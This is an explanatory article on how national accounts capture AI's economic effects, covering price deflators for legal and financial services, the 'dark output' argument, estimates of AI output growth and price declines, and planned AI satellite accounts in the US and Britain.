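| Real output | $600 | $600 | $200 |

The client has the same contract as before. Deflating with an index of contract prices correctly leaves measured output unchanged, but deflating with an index of hourly rates makes it fall by two-thirds, even though productivity has tripled.

*AI Dark Output*, a May 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI market, argues that American legal statistics already behave this way. The consumer price index for legal services has risen 4.6-fold since the government introduced it in 1987, while the price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over about 30 years. SemiAnalysis concludes that dividing receipts by prices "doesn't allow for productivity gains", but it does if the index tracks the price of the finished service.

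The figures for legal services do look odd, though. BEA (2026), compiled with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), breaks down American growth by industry. From 1997 to 2024, extra capital and labour in legal services should have added 0.016 percentage points a year to national growth. The industry added only 0.002 points, which leaves −0.014 points for total factor productivity (TFP). Taken literally, the figures mean that lawyers became less productive while they were gaining email and searchable case law. A price index that rises too fast seems a likelier explanation, but it isn't certain. Construction has a much larger productivity decline, and economists still disagree about whether it is real.

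Statisticians can also infer the quantity of a service from the number of people who provide it, without using prices. This is reasonable while each worker handles about the same number of clients. But the method assumes that output per worker stays constant, so if AI replaces a tenth of the staff, measured output falls by a tenth.

### The American changes of September 2026

The United States has just adopted a measure of this kind for one service. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced in June that BEA would estimate the quantity of portfolio management and investment advice that households buy using data from the BLS's monthly survey of employers. Previously, BEA divided households' spending by a producer price index, which tracks what sellers charge. BEA (2026) explains that the new method better reflects the timing and quantity of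 the services consumed. There is a good case for the change because managers usually charge a percentage of the assets they look after, so their fees rise with the stock market even if they do nothing differently.

A problem arises if AI changes how many people the work needs. Suppose a money management firm with 1,000 staff charges households $500 million a year. AI then lets 900 people serve the same clients equally well, and competition cuts the firm's fees to $450 million.

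| Change | Using a price index | Using employment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | −10% | −10% |
| Measured price | −10% | 0 |
| Measured quantity | 0 | −10% |

If the firm keeps its fees at $500 million instead, the employment method still shows a 10 percent fall in quantity, and the implied price rises by 11 percent. That increase goes into the price index for consumer spending, which the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. BEA did not mention an adjustment for rising productivity in either of its announcements. These fees are one component of consumer spending, so the effect on the total would be small, but the error would grow as long as the industry kept automating.

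The change for legal services is more promising. Their consumer price index has been mostly unpublished since 2023 and last appeared for September 2024. BEA kept using unpublished BLS values, which fell below the BLS's own quality standards and moved erratically. For 2024 onwards, it now uses a composite of producer prices for selected legal services that households buy. This should measure what lawyers charge more steadily, but it doesn't cover households that stop using lawyers. BEA also replaced the consumer price index for software with a composite that includes producer prices for games and hosting.

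BEA released the update on 30 September as planned. Its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* refers readers to the June preview for the improvements in method, so the new deflators are now in the published figures. BEA revised second-quarter growth upwards that day, partly because of higher consumer spending, but the deflators' effect is hard to isolate because the agency added new survey and tax data at the same time.

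### The dark output argument

SemiAnalysis uses "dark output" for value that AI helps to create but that official statistics miss or badly distort. The article describes four ways this can happen:

- Work leaves the market. A company that used to buy research briefs has its own staff produce them with AI.
- Prices collapse. Statisticians see lower receipts for a service and, without a good price index, record lower output.
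- Value appears in the wrong sector. A hospital processes its paperwork faster, but the only new sale belongs to an AI company.
- New work leaves no receipt. People use AI for jobs that were never worth paying a person to do.

The article's headline figure, $1.5 trillion or about 5 percent of American GDP, is the yearly labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or help with. SemiAnalysis calls this "exposed labor, not missing output". To choose the tasks, the firm ranked the evidence that AI can do them. A task counted only if some business had said publicly that it was using AI for that work; test scores and vendors' claims were not enough. Stronger evidence would be a company defending its AI's work in court or an insurer covering the AI's mistakes, but the firm had found neither. Most of its evidence concerned AI that helps workers rather than replacing them.

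SemiAnalysis also looks for indirect signs. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to the rest of the economy, while relative wages in them have risen. Wages could rise this way without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has ten senior analysts on $200,000 and ten juniors on $80,000, an average of $140,000. If it lets five of the juniors go, the average rises 14 percent, to $160,000. A statistician who used average pay to measure the price of analysis would record inflation. The pattern fits displacement by AI, but it would also appear if firms had cut junior hiring for any other reason.

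The article also predicts that surveys of lawyers will find higher average prices because the cheapest documents will move to AI. A simple average would rise, but price indexes normally compare the same service from one period to the next, so losing the cheap work doesn't raise them by itself.

### A $10,000 service for $10

SemiAnalysis uses a hypothetical firm that pays $10,000 for a human resources service to show how measured output can disappear. If an AI provider takes over the service at the same price, the accounts still record the output. But if the firm does the work itself with $10 of tokens (the small units of text AI companies charge for), then, according to the article, "GDP has declined by $9,990 despite the same work being done."

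That conclusion is wrong for this example. The service is an intermediate input, so the buyer's value added rises when the buyer stops paying for it. Suppose the buyer is a manufacturer that sells households goods worth $100,000 and has no other purchases. The AI provider in the middle column also needs $10 of tokens.

| | Human supplier | AI supplier, same price | In-house, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
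| Manufacturer's sales | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Its intermediate inputs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Manufacturer's value added | $90,000 | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Service supplier's value added | $10,000 | $9,990 | $0 |
| Token seller's value added | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| **GDP** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

GDP is the same in all three cases because households buy the same goods at the same price. But the income that the supplier's staff earned as wages becomes profit for the manufacturer.

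The result is similar if a company replaces its own employees with AI. The wages a company pays are already part of its value added, so replacing a clerk paid $60,000 with $500 of tokens moves $500 of value added from the company to the AI company and leaves GDP unchanged. In the hospital example, the savings on paperwork likewise stay in the hospital's value added as profit, and statisticians would credit the AI company only with what the hospital pays it.

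Competition may later force the manufacturer to pass on its saving. If it cuts its prices by $9,990 in total, GDP in current dollars falls to $90,010. But the price index for its goods also falls by 9.99 percent, so real GDP is still $100,000 ($90,010 / 0.9001). The collapse in the price of the service therefore shows up in the price of the goods, which statisticians can measure fairly well. If the buyer were a consultancy or a clinic, its prices would be harder to measure.

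GDP could still fall if the people who lost their jobs cut their spending while the manufacturer's owners save their new profits. Shops would then sell less and factories would make less. This would be a real recession, and the accounts would correctly record it. If the former staff find other work, GDP rises by whatever they produce there.

So the effect of replacing a $10,000 service depends on who bought it and for what. The table assumes that an American AI company sells the $10 of tokens, and shows the change in American GDP at current prices before anything else adjusts:

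| What the $10,000 paid for | Change in GDP |
|---|---|
| A running cost of a business, from an American supplier | $0 |
| The same service from a foreign supplier | +$10,000 |
| A lasting asset for a business, such as custom software | −$9,990 |
| A service that an American supplier exported | −$9,990 |
| A service for a household | −$9,990 |

SemiAnalysis's $1.5 trillion figure is right for the last three rows, but it can't be used to judge how important they are, because the firm sorts labour by task and occupation rather than by who buys the result.

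Software may be the most important of these cases. BEA bases the value of in-house software on programmers' wages, so if AI cuts the work on a program from 100 hours to 10, recorded investment in current dollars falls by 90 percent, even if the program is just as useful. Real investment falls too unless the deflator drops by a similar amount. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same problem for films, designs and music, which businesses can now produce at almost no cost. Market prices would be hard to use instead, because it is unclear what the unit of a song is, or whether an AI-generated song is worth as much as one by a famous band.

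### A $150 will for 50 cents

When households use AI for work they used to pay for, the effect on measured output depends on the price index and on what they do with the money they save. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a basic will, which costs $150 from a provider today and about $0.50 with AI. Suppose a household spends $1,000, with $150 going to a will and $850 to other goods whose prices don't change. It then switches to an equally good AI will.

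| | Saves the $149.50 | Spends it on other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in current dollars | $850.50 | $1,000.00 |
| Real spending, if the index links the two wills | $1,000.00 | $1,149.50 |
| Real spending, if it doesn't | $850.50 | $1,000.00 |

Linking means treating the AI will as the old product at a new price. The index for wills then falls by 99.7 percent, so the household still consumes $150 worth of wills at the old prices. Without the link, statisticians record that the household stopped buying legal services and bought 50 cents' worth of software. Real output is $149.50 too low either way, but the two errors would look very different in the news. If the household saves the money, the accounts show a 15 percent slump although it has everything it had before. If it spends the money, and the people who used to prepare wills now make the extra goods, the accounts show no growth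 when there was quite a lot. (The exact growth rate depends on the index formula. The Fisher index gives 16 percent.)

The new American deflator for legal services won't make this link, because it tracks the prices of legal services and AI companies sell the replacement as software. A full link could also overstate real spending, since part of what a client pays a lawyer for is advice, and someone to sue if the will turns out to be invalid. If the AI version is worth only 60 percent as much, real spending in the first column should be $850 + $90 = $940. Someone would have to estimate that percentage and separately correct the price of AI for quality.

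A household that already has a chatbot may not even spend 50 cents. It can draft the will itself, which moves the work outside the production boundary. Drafting a will passes Margaret Reid's test for household work, but like home cooking, it doesn't count towards GDP. SemiAnalysis groups this case with companies that bring work in-house, but a company's in-house work stays inside the production boundary, and its result enters GDP through what the company sells.

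AI can also move work in the other direction. Coyle and Poquiz report that companies are trying out humanoid robots for household chores in people's homes. If a couple who did their own cleaning start renting a robot for $300 a month, consumption rises by $3,600 a year, though their home may be no cleaner. If they had instead replaced a paid cleaner with a robot they bought, GDP would include the robot in the year they bought it but none of its cleaning afterwards.

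### Work that nobody used to buy

SemiAnalysis expects new work to become much more important than replaced work in the long run. In its example, the price of a literature review drops from $2,000 to $2, so a company orders one before every project.

Suppose the company used to order no reviews and now orders 500 a year for $1,000. At the old price of $2,000 each, they would have cost $1 million, but the company wasn't willing to pay that price, so each review is worth less than $2,000 to it. If the reviews lead to better products that customers pay more for, the gain enters GDP through the company's sales. If they don't change anything the company sells, they are just a cost. So new work done for a business doesn't need its own entry in GDP. When a job applicant uses AI to prepare for an interview, the benefit is harder to account for, because there is no later sale from which to tell whether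 it helped.

There is little evidence so far on how much new work AI does. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic's usage data from March 2026, in which computing and mathematics accounted for 37 percent of tokens. Yet software investment contributed no more to GDP growth than its earlier trend would predict. The firm reads this as a hint of unrecorded output, and valuing in-house software at cost would hide such output. But the data would also fit if many of those tokens went to code that nobody ends up using. Token counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a million tokens can produce either a useful contract or junk.

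### Services that governments provide

When a company cuts its staff costs, the savings become profit, so its value added stays the same. A government office makes no profit, and accountants value its output at cost, so the same cut lowers its measured output.

A hypothetical benefits office pays 100 people $50,000 each to process 200,000 claims a year. AI lets 60 people process the same number of claims, and the office buys $200,000 of software services.

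| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Purchased AI services | $0 | $0.2 million |
| Output at cost | $5.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Claims processed | 200,000 | 200,000 |

GDP in current dollars falls by $1.8 million, unless the government spends the savings elsewhere, or cuts taxes and households spend the money. Real output falls by 36 percent if statisticians deflate the costs with an index of pay and prices, but stays the same if they count claims.

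American figures for past decades already reflect this method. In BEA's industry accounts, federal, state and local government together added 0.194 percentage points a year to growth from 1997 to 2024, of which 0.009 points, less than 5 percent, came from productivity. For the whole economy, productivity's share of growth was 28 percent. Measuring output mostly by inputs would produce a productivity figure near zero however much government offices improved, though they may well have improved more slowly than companies.

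Counting claims or operations solves only part of the measurement problem. Coyle and Poquiz note that efforts to measure quality in education and health have often focused on outputs rather than outcomes, while AI's main benefit may be better outcomes. If AI helps doctors catch an illness early and hospital admissions fall from 300 to 240, output measured by admissions drops by 20 percent because patients are healthier.

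They also warn that AI could lower measured output by removing inefficient scheduling and administration that used to count towards GDP. This is a risk for public services and services people buy directly. Cutting administration inside a company doesn't necessarily lower GDP, for the same reason GDP didn't fall when the manufacturer dropped its human resources supplier.

### Early estimates by industry

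With no line for AI in the American accounts, economists at BEA have looked for its effects indirectly, as BEA's *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* explains. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, compared industries that used AI relatively heavily with the rest, before and after 2022. They estimated

y(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + β × D(s) × Post(t) + ε(i,t)

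In this equation, y is an outcome such as productivity growth in industry i in year t. The term α captures lasting differences between industries, and γ captures anything that affects all of them in a given year. D is 1 if the industry belongs to a sector s in the top quarter for AI use, and Post is 1 in 2022 and 2023. The coefficient β is the extra growth in AI-intensive industries after 2021, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

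For TFP, β is 2.1 percentage points a year. The study's averages show where that comes from:

| Average TFP growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| Other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **2.15** |

About 40 percent of the estimated effect therefore comes from a drop in productivity growth in the industries that used less AI. The method assumes that without AI, productivity growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That is a strong assumption for 2022 and 2023, when the economy was still adjusting after the pandemic.

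The gain also didn't come from faster output growth. Relative to other industries, and to their own past, the contributions to output growth in AI-intensive industries changed as follows:

| | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Capital | −0.46 |
| Labour | −0.76 |
| Purchased inputs | −1.65 |
| TFP | +2.15 |
| **Output** | **−0.72** |

The figures for capital and output are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These industries did use less labour and buy less from other firms, mainly services, which we would expect if companies were bringing work in-house, as in the $10,000 example. But TFP is whatever remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so it also contains every measurement error. TFP looks too high when a free chatbot helps an accountant, because the chatbot is an unrecorded input, and too low if statisticians miss some of the accountant's extra output.

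The estimate's size is a reason to doubt it. A sector counted as AI-intensive if about 7 percent of its companies used AI in 2022, including companies that had only tested it. If firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster to raise the industry's annual productivity growth by 2 points. Nearly a quarter of companies also said they didn't know whether they used AI.

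Highfill and Samuels then reran the analysis with the sectors that had used AI most in 2018. Finance and insurance replaced education in the top group, and the other four sectors stayed the same. The estimated effect on productivity was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The labour saving held for both groups of sectors, so it is the more reliable finding.

Neither version supports the idea that AI displaces junior staff first, at least in those years. In the main version, hours worked by people under 25, relative to those of workers aged 25 to 44, grew 2.8 points a year faster than they otherwise would have, though the young workers' relative pay fell. The economists recommend more detailed surveys with the same questions every year. Coyle and Poquiz add that agencies should record how much companies spend on AI services, since most surveys record only whether companies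 use any.

In April 2026, BEA extended the industry accounts to 2024. From 2021 to 2024, TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the eleven AI-intensive industries, though BEA does not claim that AI was the cause. Across the whole economy, TFP growth slowed slightly, from 0.66 percent a year in 1997–2021 to 0.60 percent in 2021–2024. Total growth rose because labour's contribution more than doubled, from 0.51 to 1.13 points a year. Some of that increase was recovery from the pandemic, but we would expect the opposite if AI had already replaced paid workers on a large scale by 2024.

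## How fast does AI output grow once quality is counted?

In its early estimates, BEA looked for AI in the output of the industries that use it. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) instead estimates how much AI systems themselves produce. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. They found that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

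### From electricity to output

No agency records how much computing AI companies use, so Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity use. Suppose a data centre draws 1,500 kilowatts and each chip, including its cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts. Then about 1,000 chips must be running. If such a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the data centre produces $2,500 of computing an hour. Korinek and McKelvey repeat this calculation for every type of chip, using the lowest contract rent they could find for each. Because many companies own their chips and pay no rent, much of the total is imputed, like the rent that national accounts assign to people who own their homes.

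| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Spending per H100 | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |

As a check, they also estimated worldwide spending from chip sales. It grew by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with 145 and 142 percent in the American figures. Spending more than doubled each year by both methods, but the exact rate is uncertain.

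Korinek and McKelvey next divide the computing between inference (running finished models for users) and training and research. Very little data exists on this split, so they assume it is equal. They then adjust each half for quality separately.

For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. They group models into tiers by performance, take the cheapest price per token in each tier, and link the months with a Fisher index. A new tier enters the index a month after it appears, so its launch doesn't affect the index. On this basis, a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens each year. But answers to test questions also became 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers. The price therefore fell by 94 percent a year, to about 0.063 of its previous level. In 2024, spending grew 2.45-fold,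 so

growth in inference output = 2.45 / 0.063 ≈ 39-fold

This method counts free chatbots too, because it starts from computing instead of sales.

Training has no market price, so Korinek and McKelvey rely on earlier research, which found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds a year. Computing capacity grew 3.1-fold in 2024, and each unit achieved about 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, so training output grew about 8.8-fold.

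The average of 39.0 and 8.8 is 23.9, which is growth of 2,290 percent. For 2025, the figure is 2,271 percent. A simple average puts a lot of weight on the faster-growing half, however. When two products have equal shares of spending in both years, the Fisher index is the geometric mean of their growth, √(39.0 × 8.8) = 18.5, or about 1,750 percent. The assumed split matters too:

| Share of computing used for inference | Simple weighted average | Fisher index |
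|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.9-fold | 14.3-fold |
| 50% | 23.9-fold | 18.5-fold |
| 70% | 29.9-fold | 24.0-fold |

The true split could be far from half. Denain and Wu point out that AI companies use a lot of computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, so the size of the final training runs is a poor guide to research as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It is unclear how much of the rest produces the kind of tokens whose price the index tracks.

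### How fast do AI prices fall?

The 94 percent fall in price accounts for most of the growth in inference output. Better chips explain only a little of that fall. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which leaves an almost 11-fold yearly improvement that chips don't explain. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) rank better algorithms ahead of both better chips and new data centres as a source of growth.

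Other researchers have found slower price falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of 13, or 92 percent, each year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

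They also found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A price index will therefore fall faster if it includes new levels of performance early and gives them a large weight. Korinek and McKelvey's index adds them after a month, so it captures most of the steep early drop. An older estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the score chosen, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

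Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. At constant quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or 52 percent. With the matched-model method that statistical agencies use for software, they fell by only 10 percent. (Another version of the paper has 40 and 7 percent.)

If spending grows 2.45-fold, these estimates imply very different growth in output:

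| Source of the price estimate | Yearly fall in price | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 92% | 32-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 80–90% | 12- to 25-fold |
| Zhu, constant quality | 52% | 5.1-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | 10% | 2.7-fold |

Part of the gap probably comes from which models' prices each study measures. The faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given standard, while Zhu's sample includes the many models still sold at higher prices. Not all customers switch to the cheapest option. According to *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on OpenRouter, a model that costs 10 percent less gets only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The 94 percent figure describes a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, so it is too high for most other customers.

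Zhu's work also shows how sensitive such indexes are to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73. A set of tests can rank models correctly and still be a poor basis for a deflator, which depends on how much better one model is than another.

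The adjustment for training is even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing used to train it and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models, they estimated k at 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 a year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it matter a lot: one Llama family gives 4-fold and another gives 20-fold. The full range runs from 1 to 50. With the central estimate of 6, training output would have grown about 19-fold in 2024 instead of 8.8-fold.

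### Computer chips and lamplight

Statisticians have missed large price falls before, including in computer chips. Suppose a company sells a chip for $300. A year later it launches one that is twice as fast, also for $300, and still charges $300 for the old one. Statisticians using the matched-model method compare each chip's price with its own earlier price and find no change, although the price of computing has halved. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found in 2018 that Intel had begun to price its processors this way in the 2000s. By their estimate, processor prices adjusted for quality fell by roughly 40 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10 percent a year. Zhu's two figures differ for much the same reason, since AI companies tend to replace a model instead of cutting its price.

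The classic example of such an error is the price of light. In a 1996 history of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light rather than the price of the candles, oil and electricity that produce it. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and roughly a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional price indexes showed lighting becoming three to five times as expensive over the same period, so they were wrong by a factor of around 1,000. That error grew by less than 4 percent a year over almost two centuries. If AI prices really fall by 94 percent a year and statisticians record a fall of 10 percent, the error will become as large in under three years.

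### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called "AI GDP". They imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. It keeps the models it trains, which count as investment. It also imports chips, but these count as investment too, so the import and the investment cancel out.

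| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The figure for AI services is rough. Korinek and McKelvey multiply the computing cost of inference by 1.5 to allow for what customers pay for the model and the software around it. The $219 billion rental value of the computing makes up most of AI GDP. Net AI GDP would be much smaller, because it subtracts the depreciation of the chips.

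AI GDP was less than 1 percent of American GDP in 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600 percent a year, faster than AI production, mainly because the island's imports grew more slowly than its output. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, more than American GDP, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

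### Why GDP hardly moves

If AI output grows this fast, one might expect GDP to soar. But most AI services are intermediate inputs. Suppose an AI company sells 10 of services to an insurer, which sells households policies worth 100. The next year the price of AI falls to a sixteenth. The insurer still spends 10, so it gets 16 times as much AI, but it sells the same policies as before. At the first year's prices:

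| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's value added | 10 | 160 |
| Insurer's output | 100 | 100 |
| Insurer's AI inputs | 10 | 160 |
| Insurer's value added | 90 | −60 |
| **GDP** | **100** | **100** |

The insurer's negative value added means only that the amount of AI it used would, at the old price of AI, have cost more than its policies. A better deflator for AI would make measured productivity much higher in the AI industry and much lower among its customers, without changing GDP.

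Products sold to final users do affect GDP, and there the usual rule of thumb is

contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of GDP × real growth

An industry that makes up 0.5 percent of GDP and grows by 40 percent adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. If its prices fall as fast as its output rises, its share stays at 0.5 percent, and another 40 percent increase the next year again adds only 0.2 points. Semiconductors roughly followed this pattern for decades. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to a country whose export prices collapse as it exports more, a situation that the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958.

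They also estimate an upper bound. If all the improvement in AI had carried through directly to final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. A rough calculation for 2025 gives a similar answer. AI services were worth $68 billion in 2024, or 0.23 percent of GDP, and grew 3,754 percent in real terms the next year. Multiplying that share by the growth rate gives 8.7 points, with the extra services valued at 2024 prices. At 2025 prices, the extra services were worth only $160 billion, or about half a point. The Fisher index, which averages the two results, gives 4.5 points, some of which the accounts already record.

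When prices change this quickly, the result depends on how often the index is linked. Linking it every quarter instead of every year would reduce the 4.5 points to about 1.5, assuming steady growth through the year, because the prices in each link would be closer together. An upper bound of 4 points therefore results partly from the formula.

Training, by contrast, counts as investment, so it doesn't cancel out. If statisticians recorded all the training spending that Korinek and McKelvey count, and used their quality adjustment, training would have added about 0.8 percentage points to growth in 2025. That is much less than the upper bound for AI services, but it doesn't depend on what customers do with AI.

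### What extra capability is worth

The upper bound assumes that 16 times as much capability is worth 16 times as much in final products. The economist Timothy Taylor doubts this on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), because extra speed and power may be worth less to users once they have enough. If a company's AI already sorts its invoices correctly, a model 16 times as capable can't sort them more accurately. Taylor makes a similar point about computers. According to the consumer price index, a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model cost three-quarters less by 2018, but by then few people would have wanted one.

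Test scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work. Ho and colleagues note that the tests often lack realism and lean towards subjects such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a trial from November 2026 in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. Test scores can also understate the value of an improvement. A small gain in reliability may add little to a score but allow a company to stop checking every answer, which could be worth a great deal.

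Even if customers had no use for more AI, the fall in price would have saved them about $64 billion in 2025, or 0.2 percent of GDP, on the same services they bought the year before. Any further benefit depends on what they did with the additional AI. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the mismeasurement of AI currently changes headline GDP much.

They do argue that AI could eventually affect GDP far more than chips or free websites did. People mostly used those technologies to help them work or in their leisure time, so human time limited the gains. If AI can do the work without people, that limit weakens, and customers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. An insurer could then use 16 times as much AI to handle more claims without hiring anyone, although it would still need customers to buy the extra policies.

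The fall in prices may also slow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If AI prices level off, spending will grow as fast as output, and AI's share of GDP will rise.

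## Can statistical agencies build accounts that show AI?

Korinek and McKelvey had to estimate AI production from electricity use because no statistical agency publishes a figure for it. Agencies in the United States and Britain are now trying to produce one. The usual tool is a satellite account, like the ones for household work. It would collect AI's share of many industries in one place and leave GDP unchanged.

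### What an AI account has to contain

The account has to show who makes AI products, who buys them, how much comes from abroad and how much counts as investment. For an imaginary country, it might look like this:

| Supply of AI products | | Use of AI products | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic producers | 90 | Intermediate inputs of businesses | 70 |
| Imports | 30 | Households | 15 |
| | | Investment | 25 |
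| | | Exports | 10 |
| **Total** | **120** | **Total** | **120** |

If the domestic producers buy 50 of electricity and other inputs from other industries, their value added is 40, which is AI's direct contribution to GDP. A calculation from final spending and imports alone would give 15 + 25 + 10 − 30 = 20, because it leaves out the 70 that businesses use up and counts the other industries' 50 as part of AI's contribution.

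*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) explains how BEA would build such an account. Statisticians first choose which products count as AI, then estimate how much of each broader product category is AI. Finally, they use BEA's supply and use tables, which record who makes and who buys each product, to work out value added, jobs and pay by industry.

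The second step is the hardest. As of April 2026, BEA's tables had separate lines for three types of powered circular saw blade but only one for all engineering services, and none for AI alone (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*). AI models are counted somewhere in software, computer services and research, and trade statistics combine AI chips with other chips. Yet Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

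Statisticians therefore need outside data to split the categories, and every source has gaps. Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue, but company reports don't always separate American production from foreign. In 2019 a government survey found 2,590 companies spending on AI research, but later surveys haven't covered this spending consistently.

Highfill and colleagues also suggest estimating AI's share from the pay of data scientists and similar staff, perhaps as an upper limit, since these people do other work too. But the estimate could be too low if AI producers spend less on wages, relative to their output, than the rest of the industry. Suppose a software industry consists of an AI lab and a payroll software company, each with output of 100. The lab pays 10 in wages, all to AI specialists, and spends most of the rest on computing. The payroll company pays 50 in wages to ordinary programmers.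 AI specialists then earn only a sixth of the industry's wages, although AI makes up half of its output.

Even a complete account of AI production would show little of what AI does for its users. In one of BEA's examples, a software company pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 belongs in the account. If the tool also made the programmers faster, the gain would appear in the company's profit, where nobody could separate it from the rest.

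### The American and British projects

In June 2026, BEA's director promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics" on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora, 2026). They don't seem to have appeared by early December. Arora's description of AI production includes building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy, but BEA's economists had left open whether data centre construction belonged in the account. Data centres are among the largest investments in the country, so including them makes a large difference to the total. It would help if BEA published each part separately so that readers could choose which to count.

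Britain's ONS set out its plan in September 2026 in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. A thematic account is a satellite account that gathers products from across the main accounts. ONS has identified several product categories relevant to AI, but warns that its work so far does not count as official statistics. It lists problems with concepts, definitions, data, residency and economic ownership. In August 2026, it published *Data centres and the UK National Accounts*, part of the same series on the digital economy.

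Residency is likely to be a bigger problem for Britain than for the United States. A British law firm may subscribe to an American company's chatbot, receive its bill from an Irish subsidiary and get its answers from a data centre in Finland. The accounts should record an import, but the firm may not know which country the import came from, or how much of its bill for office software is for AI.

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counted more than 5,800 AI companies in Britain, with revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. Britain has no industry code for AI, so the government's researchers used experimental methods to identify the companies. A study of AI companies tends to miss the models that banks and retailers build for themselves, which a product-based account should include.

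### What the main proposals would reveal

Several economists want agencies to collect new kinds of data. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, recommends eleven changes, mostly to existing surveys and government records. Brookings proposes an index of AI use based on AI companies' records. Coyle and Poquiz want statistics on tasks and outcomes. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of computing capacity could become part of a satellite account.

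Suppose an insurer starts using AI to write letters to customers, for $2 million a year. It keeps all its staff, who spend the time they save on disputed claims, and it now settles these in 20 days instead of 30. Each source of data would pick up something different:

| Source | What it would record |
|---|---|
| AI satellite account | $2 million of AI services bought by the insurance industry |
| Goldschlag's surveys | One more company using AI, with no layoffs because of it |
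| Brookings' index | More tokens used in insurance |
| Coyle and Poquiz's statistics | Hours moved from letters to disputes, and faster settlements |
| Korinek and McKelvey's capacity estimate | Slightly more computing nationwide, with no link to insurance |

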